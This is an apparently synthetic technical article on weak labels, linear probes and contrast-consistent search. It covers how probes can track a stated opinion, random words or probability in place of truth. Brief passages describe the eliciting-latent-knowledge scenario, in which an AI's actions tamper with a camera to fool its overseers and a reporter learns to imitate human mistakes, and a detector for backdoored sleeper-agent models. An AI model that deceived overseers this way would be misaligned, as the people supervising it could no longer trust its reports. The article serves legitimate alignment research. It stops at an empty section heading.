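# Rival features behind weak truth and harm labels in language models

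## Why weak labels leave open what is learned

Weak labels are training labels from a supervisor that makes errors and is less capable than the model being trained. The supervisor can be a crowd worker who marks statements as true or false, or a small language model that marks requests as harmful to train a larger one. Besides containing errors, weak labels don't determine which property of a text the trained model will use to judge new examples. A large language model has information about many properties of any text it reads, such as whether the text is true, how probable it is as a piece of writing, what some person would say about it, and how its author worded it. Several of these properties agree with "true" or "harmful" on most examples. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so the model can earn most of the reward by using any one of them.

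AI safety researchers study this problem because they expect people to supervise models on questions that people cannot answer reliably. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could say with confidence whether that code is safe to run, but somebody would still have to label it.

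### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. This list is called an activation, and it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a vector in that space. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying their matching entries and adding the products, which gives a single number, the score.

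Some directions correspond to properties that people have words for. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) examined how LLaMA-2, a family of open models, represents simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In the larger models, true and false statements separated along a direction that generalized across many topics. Researchers usually find such a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a score and compares it with a threshold. They fit the probe to activations and labels while the language model stays fixed.

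The simplest way to fit a probe is to take the difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation for statements labelled "true" and μ₋ is the average for those labelled "false". This ignores how widely the activations spread within each group. Fisher's linear discriminant corrects for the spread by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which gives less weight to directions along which statements with the same label differ a lot. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the average squared difference between score and label, gives the same direction as Fisher's method.

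A common measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for its best probes of truthfulness and sentiment in three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

Unlike probing, fine-tuning changes the model's own weights by training it on new examples, which can also change the activations that a probe would read. Most of the evidence on rival features comes from probes and prompts, and a result about a probe may not hold for a fine-tuned model.

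For fine-tuning on weak labels, Burns and colleagues introduced a measure called performance gap recovered, or PGR. It needs three accuracies: that of the weak supervisor, that of the strong student after fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, and that of a ceiling model, the same strong model after fine-tuning on correct labels. Then

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 0.5. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference task with small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI research agents then reached 0.97 on the same task. On the mathematics task, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer is often correct, so a student can predict well from answer frequency without using anything the strong model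 has learned. PGR measures how much accuracy a student gains, but not which feature the gain came from.

### Decodable and used

A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from a model's activations, and used if the model's output depends on it. A decodable property may not be used, because researchers fit the probe after the model has been trained, so the probe has no effect on what the model learns. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments that test whether models use the properties probes recover. In one, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Some properties that probes had recovered very well turned out to matter little for the model's predictions. In an earlier experiment on subject–verb agreement, nudging the activations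 along a probe's gradient improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test agreement, so the probe had found something the model relied on.

Marks and Tegmark measured the gap for truth by shifting the activations of LLaMA-2-13B along the directions of different probes and recording how far the model's verdict on false statements moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. A logistic-regression probe fitted on statements about cities scored 0.13. A difference-in-means probe fitted on the same statements scored 0.77, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two probes had similar scores of 0.55 and 0.58.

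Newer models show the same split to varying degrees. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models by adding a direction to the activations while the model ran, keeping the side effect on unrelated text constant. Their best truthfulness probe moved the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means, but for sentiment the best probe steered about as well. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), probes confined to directions with a large effect on later layers were slightly less accurate (a median of 90.4% instead of 93.8%) but steered better in all four model families, by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. So part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from directions that hardly affect the rest of the network.

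Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring of the kind described here, which only needs the information to be present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The detector's score is based on the difference in means between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and it picked out the triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%.

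Training on weak labels uses the same information. A decodable property that didn't influence the model's output before fine-tuning may come to influence it during fine-tuning, if the property agrees with the labels well enough. Any such property is a candidate for what the model learns, and truth is only one of them.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its best-known form. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast looks good to a human. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the camera. To forecast the camera's view correctly, the predictor must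 represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

The natural remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". Humans provide the training answers, in scenes simple enough for them to follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* takes the predictor's own account of the scene and converts it into human terms. If the predictor represents a fake diamond, the answer is "no".
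- The *human simulator* takes only what a human would see, the video and the actions, and works out what a human would conclude from them. If the fake is convincing, the answer is "yes".

The two reporters give the same answer and receive the same reward wherever the human gets the answer right. They give different answers only where a human would go wrong, and those scenes are missing from the training set because nobody can label them.

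With flawless labels, what is learned depends on the inductive bias of training, its tendency to settle on one of several solutions that fit equally well. This tendency is not guaranteed to favour the translator. A translator has to map the predictor's concepts onto ours, and if the predictor uses very different concepts, the mapping may be longer than a description of how a person reasons. Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A translator must store the exact cell pattern behind each object that a human observer can name, and the storage this takes grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The storage needed for the observer's rules of thumb about how such objects move grows more slowly, so for large enough objects the simulator can be the simpler program. A capable predictor may also already contain a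 model of human reasoning, which a reporter could reuse.

Flawed labels favour the simulator even more, because it is rewarded for reproducing the human's mistakes while the translator is penalised for giving the right answer. Christiano and colleagues note that a systematic error of any size lets the simulator reach a lower loss. They still consider errors the more tractable half of the problem. Trainers could penalise only those answers that a human confidently judges to be worse than an alternative, have a second AI point out how the human might be mistaken, or recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter. If training were somewhat biased towards the translator, it could also tolerate a small error rate. For a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples, that means a rate well below one in 10,000. Weak labels, with error rates of 10% or 30%, far exceed this.

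This is a worst-case argument, because Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unusual. Their report therefore shows that training could find a human simulator, but not how likely this is. Experiments with today's models may understate how hard it will be to avoid copying the supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human behaviour prominently, whereas a large model that learns from a small model's labels may have no ready-made feature for imitating the small model.

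### A thousand statements

Suppose 1,000 statements each have a weak label. Let T be the truth of a statement and H a certain person's opinion of whether it is true, which the model can predict. The label, T and H are each +1 (true) or −1 (false).

| Statements | T matches the label | H matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| 725 | yes | yes |
| 175 | yes | no |
| 75 | no | yes |
| 25 | no | no |

T matches the labels on 900 statements (90%) and H matches them on 800 (80%). The supervisor is therefore wrong about 100 statements, and the person makes the same mistake on 75 of them. The two candidate features, T and H, give different answers on 250 statements. These statements are the conflict set, and only they can show which feature a probe follows.

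We assume that T and H lie along two perpendicular directions in the activations, with strengths a and b, so a statement's activation is aT along the first direction and bH along the second. These strengths determine salience, which Marks and Tegmark use to mean the amount of variance along a direction. This is a² for T and b² for H. We also assume that half the labels are +1 and half are −1, and that the proportions in the table hold in both halves.

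Among statements with the label +1, T averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and H averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Among statements with the label −1 the averages are −0.8 and −0.6. The difference in means therefore points along (0.8a, 0.6b), apart from a factor of two that has no effect on the classification. Projecting an activation onto it gives the score

0.8a²T + 0.6b²H.

Strength is squared because it both moves the two averages apart when the researcher fits the probe and enlarges the projection of every new statement. On the conflict set, T and H have opposite signs, so the one with the larger coefficient determines the probe's classification.

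If a = b, the coefficients of T and H are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, and the probe follows T on all 250 conflicts. It then matches the labels 90% of the time and the truth 100% of the time, while its supervisor matches the truth only 90% of the time. If b = 3a, the ratio is 0.8 to 5.4, and the probe follows H on all 250 conflicts, although H fits the labels worse. Its agreement with the labels drops to 80% and its agreement with the truth to 75%, which gives a PGR of −1.5 with a ceiling of 100%. The switch comes where 0.8a² = 0.6b², at b/a of about 1.15, so H needs to be only about 15% stronger than T to cancel T's advantage of ten percentage points in fit to the labels.

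A researcher could easily miss that the probe has switched from tracking facts to tracking someone's opinion. Its AUROC against the weak labels is 0.95 when a = b and 0.925 when b = 3a, and in most experiments a difference that small would look like noise.

Least squares without a penalty, by contrast, follows T in every conflict. T and H have a correlation of 0.5, since they agree on 750 statements and disagree on 250. The best weights t and h for predicting the label satisfy t + 0.5h = 0.8 and 0.5t + h = 0.6, which gives t = 0.67 and h = 0.27. These weights apply to T and H themselves, whatever their strengths. If H becomes three times as strong, the fitted weight along its direction shrinks to a third and the score doesn't change.

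In practice, most probes are trained with a penalty λ on large weights. This makes a feature's strength matter again, because a probe can use a faint feature only by giving it a large weight. The family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker study, (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), runs from Fisher's discriminant at small λ to the difference in means at large λ. In the example with b = 3a, the probe switches from T to H at λ ≈ 0.59a². Early stopping has a similar effect. When gradient descent on the squared error starts from zero, its first step points exactly along the difference in means, and it reaches the least-squares solution only with further training. Two researchers with the same data and model could therefore get different probes, one for truth and one for opinion, because one of them trained for longer.

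So far the feature that fits the labels better has been the right one. Now suppose the labels copy H exactly, as they would if the person had written them. H fits 100% of the labels and T only 75%, so least squares gives T a weight of 0 and H a weight of 1. The probe fits its labels perfectly but has learned the wrong feature, as a human simulator does on a larger scale. More examples of the same kind and longer training would not correct this. The difference in means now gives 0.5a²T + b²H, which still follows T if a is more than about 1.41 times b. In that case the probe follows the truth because the method is crude and the truth direction is prominent, but it disagrees with a quarter of its training labels.

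| Labels | Method | Strengths | Follows in conflicts | Agrees with labels | Agrees with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | difference in means | b = a | T | 90% | 100% |
| Original | difference in means | b = 3a | H | 80% | 75% |
| Original | least squares | any | T | 90% | 100% |
| Copy of H | difference in means | b = a | H | 100% | 75% |
| Copy of H | difference in means | a = 2b | T | 75% | 100% |
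| Copy of H | least squares | any | H | 100% | 75% |

To predict the right-hand column, one has to know how well each candidate feature fits the labels, how salient each is in the activations, and how the researcher trained the probe.

### From the arithmetic to neural networks

Real activations seem to contain strong directions of the troublesome kind. Sadeghi and Becker's best probe reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, while the plain difference in means reached only 0.60–0.89. But the difference in means steered truthfulness better, so it would be premature to call one direction the real truth feature and the other a mistake.

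In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment to the thousand statements for networks that learn by gradient descent through many layers. They trained small networks from scratch on synthetic data with two features. They varied each feature's *predictivity*, or how well it fitted the labels, separately from its *availability*, which they set mainly by scaling the feature up or down. One feature fitted the labels 90% of the time. The other fitted them less well but was more available, up to 64 times as strong in some runs. Linear networks stayed close to the statistically best use of the two features, much as least squares does. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to make a network favour the stronger feature, and extra depth made it do so more. ResNet-18, an image classifier, favoured whichever of two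 objects covered more pixels, even when the colour of the smaller object predicted the label better.

A language model is deep and nonlinear, so these results give some reason to expect that salience also matters in fine-tuning. But Hermann and colleagues trained their networks from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that already represents thousands of features whose strengths nobody set by hand. Fit and salience may also be hard to separate. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the correct label rose.

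Experiments on language models have compared truth or harm with a few recurring rival features. One is probability. Language models tend to assign high probability to true sentences, so a probe meant to detect truth may detect plausible text instead. Another is the opinion of a character in the prompt, the user or the public. A third is wording, since harmful requests share a vocabulary and careful, correct answers share a tone. A method can pick up a rival feature even when no labels are wrong. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without using any labels, has instead found a direction that tracks a stated opinion when the prompt contained one.

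## Random words and a stated opinion beat the right answer

A model trained on people's labels can learn to copy their mistakes, and one remedy is to train without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a way to read a model's knowledge from its activations, even on questions that no human can answer. CCS fits a linear probe to unlabelled activations. Later experiments with CCS show which rival features the probe finds when no labels favour one of them.

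### From a question to a probe

CCS turns each yes–no question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", the pair is x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one is true. For a film review, the two endings can be "positive" and "negative".

The language model reads both texts, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). These differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", whichever answer is true. Normalisation is meant to remove this difference. The researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, then does the same for the "No" texts. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but found this less important.

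The probe projects a normalised activation φ̃(x) onto a direction θ, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function σ:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b).

This number should behave like the probability that x is true. To get there, training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

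The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as those of a statement and its negation should. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would also have zero consistency loss. The confidence loss rules this out, because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The consistency and confidence losses add up to 0 + 0.01 for scores of 0.9 and 0.1, 0 + 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.49 + 0.64 for 0.9 and 0.8, where both answers are rated as true.

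To answer a question, the researcher combines the two halves into p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)] and reads a value above 0.5 as "yes". However, a confident, consistent probe that gets every question wrong has the same loss as one that gets every question right, so the loss doesn't determine which side means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, which takes one bit of information from the labels. They also described a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides, then "A and B" must be false, so the side where the probe puts "A and B" is the false side.

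They tested CCS on six models released between 2019 and 2021, including T5 and GPT-J, and on ten datasets that ranged from film reviews to common-sense questions. The baseline was zero-shot prompting, which takes the answer the model gives the higher probability, after correcting for any general preference for one answer. CCS averaged 71.2% and the baseline 67.2%. These averages exclude one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Logistic regression on the same activations, with correct labels, reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and that ceiling.

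In a test closer to the method's purpose, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS appeared to recover correct answers from the model's internal state even as its output became less accurate. The drop in output accuracy may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from imitation of falsehoods, because a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect.

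Burns and colleagues expected CCS to find truth because truth satisfies logical rules that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. After normalisation, almost the only difference between the two halves of a pair is that one is true and the other false. A feature that reliably takes opposite values on them should therefore be related to truth.

### Any yes–no property fits the loss

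A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth at all. Let h be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, for example whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take the probe

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

Substituting it into the two losses gives

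L_consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0,

where the second line holds because one of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always 0. The total loss is zero, which is the lowest possible. The probe's answer to the question is ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q). A perfect detector of truth can do no better on this loss than a perfect detector of even letter counts.

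The probe in the proof gives a high score when the appended answer matches h. Truth has the same form, because x is true when the appended answer matches the right one. A probe that only detected h would give both halves of a pair the same score, since both contain the same question, and its consistency loss would always be 1.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers imperfect ones. It uses a slightly different confidence loss, min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}², because the original has an unintended bias towards low probabilities. Under the original loss, a probe that can only output a constant does best at 0.4, although there is no reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6. The theorem takes any probe and any other set of yes–no answers g to the same questions. Wherever the probe's answer differs from g, both of its probabilities p are replaced with 1 − p. The new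 probe answers g everywhere and has exactly the same loss, so for any truth probe there is a probe with equally low loss for any other set of answers. If a probe gives 0.8 and 0.3 to the halves of a pair, the flipped version gives 0.2 and 0.7, and both have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04.

The CCS loss leaves more ambiguity than labels do, because it doesn't favour any particular answer to a training question. A label, even a wrong one, favours one answer, so two features that fit the labels equally well must agree with them equally often.

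Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, since an activation may have no direction for even letter counts, and training may not find them. Which probe training finds depends on its inductive bias, and therefore on the prompt, the optimiser and the model. The theorems therefore remove the logical argument for CCS, but which probe it finds in practice is an empirical question.

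### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added rival features to the prompts of three models. The largest was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 trained only to predict text. The others were T5, with 11 billion parameters, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, two standard methods that also use no labels. Both work on the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). PCA finds the direction along which these differences vary most and classifies each question by the sign of its difference along that direction, while k-means sorts the differences into two clusters. The team ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had done ten runs and kept the one with the lowest loss.

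In the first experiment, every prompt contained a film review followed by "positive" or "negative". The researchers then appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. CCS, PCA and k-means all classified sentiment well on Chinchilla without the extra word, but adding it reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead sorted the prompts by the added word. Many CCS probes also did this, with 100% accuracy, while others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting point.

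The outcome depended on the dataset and the model. When the task was to choose the topic of a text, the right answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the extra word, and PCA and k-means still found the answer. The extra word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models, though some of its CCS probes learned the word too. On the topic task with plain T5, every unsupervised method performed at chance, even without an extra word. Logistic regression solved the task, so the right answer was decodable from the activations but not prominent enough for a method without labels to find.

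Random words like "Banana" don't appear at the end of real reviews, so the second experiment used a more natural feature, a stated opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review came either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then "What do you think? I think it is", followed by one of the two labels. Alice was therefore wrong about half the reviews, which form a large conflict set. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time CCS did so from nearly every starting point, and the problem appeared at every layer tested. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5, but in T5-FLAN-XXL it appeared only when the opinion was repeated several times.

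The probe may have found a representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that a simpler explanation fits equally well. Each prompt contains "positive" or "negative" in two places, once in Alice's sentence and once at the end. A feature for whether the two words match is high for one half of each pair and low for the other, as the first theorem requires. A probe could detect this feature without representing Alice or opinions at all. A third possibility is that the probe tracks how predictable the ending is, since if everyone copies Alice, the most likely word after "I think it is" is the one she used.

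The third experiment avoided repeated words. Alice now answered questions about the topic of a text, and the prompt included three worked examples. In the modified version, the prompt described her as an anti-capitalist, and she gave the wrong answer when the text was about a company but the right answer otherwise. The final question did not include Alice's answer, so a probe could predict it only by applying her rule. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla did this, giving the wrong answer about companies and doing well on all other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer about companies too, although Alice's rule was also clearly visible in a plot of the activations.

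This result is the most interesting because it involves an attitude rather than a string of letters, but it is also the least secure. It did not appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, where accuracy stayed high on all topics, and T5 did poorly on other topics with or without the anti-capitalist prompt. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce it on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, none of their CCS probes followed Alice's rule. They suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model represents her attitude less clearly than Chinchilla does. Yet the rule clearly affected what the smaller models wrote. On questions about companies, zero-shot accuracy fell from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. So Mistral's output often followed Alice's rule while CCS recovered the right answer from its activations, which is what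 Burns and colleagues had hoped for.

Inserting irrelevant features also gives researchers a sanity check. A method that finds knowledge should stay accurate after the insertion. If its accuracy drops, researchers can measure how well it predicts the added feature to see whether it found that instead. Anthropic has since tested unsupervised methods on more realistic data, in work published in 2026.

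### How a linear probe can learn "Banana"

The first experiment puzzled some readers because "Banana" appears in both halves of a pair, so a direction for "Banana" gives both halves the same score, which CCS penalises. The probe needs a direction for a combination of words, with a high score for "positive … Banana" and "negative … Shed" and a low score for the other two combinations. This kind of combination is an exclusive or (XOR), whose value depends on whether two yes–no features agree or differ.

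Laurito and colleagues use such directions to explain how an irrelevant word survives normalisation. Suppose the activation has a component of +b for the first two combinations and −b for the others. Half the "positive" texts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so the component averages zero over them and normalisation subtracts nothing. The difference between the halves of a pair is then +2b for every "Banana" review and −2b for every "Shed" review. If truth has strength a, the difference along its direction is +2a for favourable reviews and −2a for unfavourable ones. The variances are 4b² and 4a², and PCA returns the direction with the larger variance. In the example of the thousand statements, the fit to the labels counted as well as the squared strength, but PCA uses no labels, so only the strength matters here.

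The explanation works only if language models have directions for such arbitrary combinations. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2023 paper, claimed that a model that represents two features linearly also represents their exclusive or, even when it has no obvious use for it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reports experiments that confirmed the claim, although Marks had thought it absurd and set out to refute it. The discussion that followed did not settle whether the combinations serve a purpose or are a by-product of features interfering with each other. Participants expected most of the combinations to be weaker than the features they combine, which would explain why they seldom affect ordinary probes. CCS is more vulnerable to them because its normalisation removes the strong direction for the final "Yes" or "No" and leaves the weaker combinations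 in place.

The arithmetic also gives "prominent" a definite meaning. Farquhar and colleagues describe the most prominent feature as the one that inductive biases favour. Taken literally, that definition makes it trivial that CCS finds the most prominent feature. Laurito and colleagues instead use variance, as Marks and Tegmark did for salience, and a researcher can measure variance before training a probe. PCA picks out the highest-variance feature by construction, so its result is predictable. CCS usually finds the same feature, but less reliably. Its results vary between starting points, and on the anti-capitalist prompt it followed Alice about half the time, while PCA did not.

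### A professor in the prompt

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the instructions, without adding a rival feature. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. With the default prompt, the model had to judge whether an answer was true or false. The second prompt opened with a Professor Smith, whose instructions were to take each question literally and not to fall for popular myths. The third used the same instructions without mentioning the professor. On Chinchilla, both longer prompts gave higher accuracy than the default, especially for PCA and k-means. On the two T5 models, the differences were less systematic.

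Asking the model to take questions literally changes the accuracy of the unsupervised methods, which should not happen if they detect what the model knows. Laurito and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B with another dataset, CommonClaim, because they found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. PCA rose from 66% with the default prompt to 79% with the professor prompt, and CCS rose from 66% to 76%. Logistic regression with correct labels scored 81% with every prompt. Truth was therefore equally decodable each time, and the wording changed only how easily an unsupervised method could find it.

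This is a practical problem for using such a method on questions beyond human knowledge. The professor prompt looks better only because somebody could check its accuracy against known answers. Without those answers, there is no principled way to choose between the prompts.

### Does the consistency loss do anything?

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often, in every case, than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. (Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions.) Since only CCS requires logical consistency, they concluded that this requirement contributes little. As they note, Scott Emmons had drawn a similar conclusion earlier in 2023 from the original results, where PCA on the same contrast pairs averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Most of the accuracy seemed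 to come from the contrast pairs.

Agreement above the level of independent methods is a low bar, since some questions are easier than others for any method. There is also a mathematical reason for the two methods to agree. Let X and Y be the scores of the two halves of a pair along some direction. After normalisation both have mean zero, and as Laurito and colleagues show, the variance that PCA maximises is

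Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the variance when the two halves have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on contrast pairs therefore rewards both confidence and consistency, as CCS does. The experiments show that contrast pairs provide consistency with almost no extra work and that an elaborate loss adds little to it, not that consistency is useless.

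Schouten and Bloem (2025) argue that *relative* contrast consistency is what matters, and rewrite CCS as an eigenvalue problem, the type of problem that PCA also solves. Their versions perform about as well as CCS on a range of datasets. They also have an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point, but this doesn't settle which feature the method should find.

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) compared CCS with untrained, random probes. Researchers choose the sign of a CCS probe afterwards to fit the correct answers, so its accuracy cannot fall below 50%, and a random direction often scores higher. On some easy datasets, random probes averaged 75%. In a comment on the post, Burns replied that moving from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth. Burns took the success of random probes as further evidence that directions related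 to truth are prominent.

Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all the previous ones. Accuracy dropped only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it fell from 92% to 91% after the first step. Roger read this as evidence of many truth-like features, among which the model's own beliefs would be hard to identify. Burns thought the 20 probes might all sort the statements in the same way, because two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions can be split along many different directions. Roger also found that removing the single direction given by the difference in means between true and false statements brought every linear probe down to about 50% accuracy, which favours Burns's reading. Settling the matter would require a conflict set on which the 20 probes give different answers.

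The probes were also less consistent than their training suggests. On new questions, CCS often classified both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. Its loss there was sometimes above 0.2, the loss from always answering 0.4. Accuracy stayed high because the probe usually gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. One probe fitted to all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each. So on ordinary data, CCS finds something that correct answers to quite different questions have in common, even though it doesn't find it by being consistent.

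### Normalising cluster by cluster

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair CCS by removing rival features before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each pair and clusters the averages. It then normalises the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately within each cluster. The average of a pair keeps what its halves have in common, such as the word "Banana", while the component for truth cancels because it is +a in one half and −a in the other. If the clusters come out as "Banana" and "Shed", the distracting component is +b for every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster, so subtracting their mean removes it. Truth remains because it still varies within the cluster.

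The table gives the average accuracy on the right answer for Mistral-7B. The random words came from a large vocabulary, and the stated opinion was Alice's view of a film review.

| Prompt | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
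| Stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Professor Smith | CCS | 76% | 76% | 81% |
| Professor Smith | PCA | 79% | 79% | 81% |

The gain was clearest with random words and held across most of the six open models that Laurito and colleagues tried, all from 2023 or 2024. Alice's stated opinion was a weaker distraction than it had been for Chinchilla. Only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B picked up her opinion, even though accuracy on sentiment was close to chance. There was nothing to gain on the professor prompt, because it contains no rival feature that varies between questions.

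Normalisation can also delete knowledge, even without clusters. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) points out that the original experiments all used datasets with equal numbers of both answers, and shows that CCS can fail when one answer is more common. The arithmetic above explains why. If a share r of the questions have the answer "yes", subtracting the mean leaves the truth direction with 4r(1 − r) times the variance it has in a balanced dataset. This is 36% at r = 0.9 and zero at r = 1.

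Clustering can create such an imbalance inside a balanced dataset. A model that has read an enthusiastic film review probably represents it as favourable before it reaches the final "positive" or "negative". That information is the same in both halves of the pair, so it survives in their average. If the clusters separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, every "positive" text in the first cluster would be true, and normalisation would erase what the probe should find. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no information about knowledge, which they say seems to hold in practice but needs further study. The gains in the table suggest that it held well enough for these reviews, where the inserted words gave the clustering a stronger feature to separate the texts by. Without correct answers, a researcher would have trouble telling whether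 normalisation had removed a distraction or knowledge.

### More rules of logic

Another possible repair is to require a probe to be consistent not only under negation but also under "and" and "or", or with the rules of probability. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to exclude trivial features such as "Banana", but not people's opinions. Someone who thinks coherently rejects the negation of whatever they accept, so a human simulator can pass the same logical tests as a direct translator.

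Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and a model can store very many features at once. Their experiments don't settle this, because what looked like a feature for the stated opinion may have been one for a matching word, and the anti-capitalist result did not replicate on smaller models. Models fine-tuned to answer as two characters allow a more direct test, because researchers know in advance which answers belong to which character.

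## True statements and probable statements

Language models learn to predict text, and true statements are usually easier to predict than false ones. After "The city of Paris is in", a model gives "France" a much higher probability than "Vietnam". Labelling such statements as true or false therefore also sorts nearly all of them into probable and improbable, so a probe trained on the labels could learn either property. Every language model already computes probability, so it doesn't have to be inserted into the prompts, as Farquhar and colleagues did with "Banana" and Alice's opinion.

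Probability can also mislead fine-tuned models, such as reward models that favour probable text. But most experiments that tested probability against truth used probes on frozen models, and the best-known used models from 2023.

### Probes that failed on "not"

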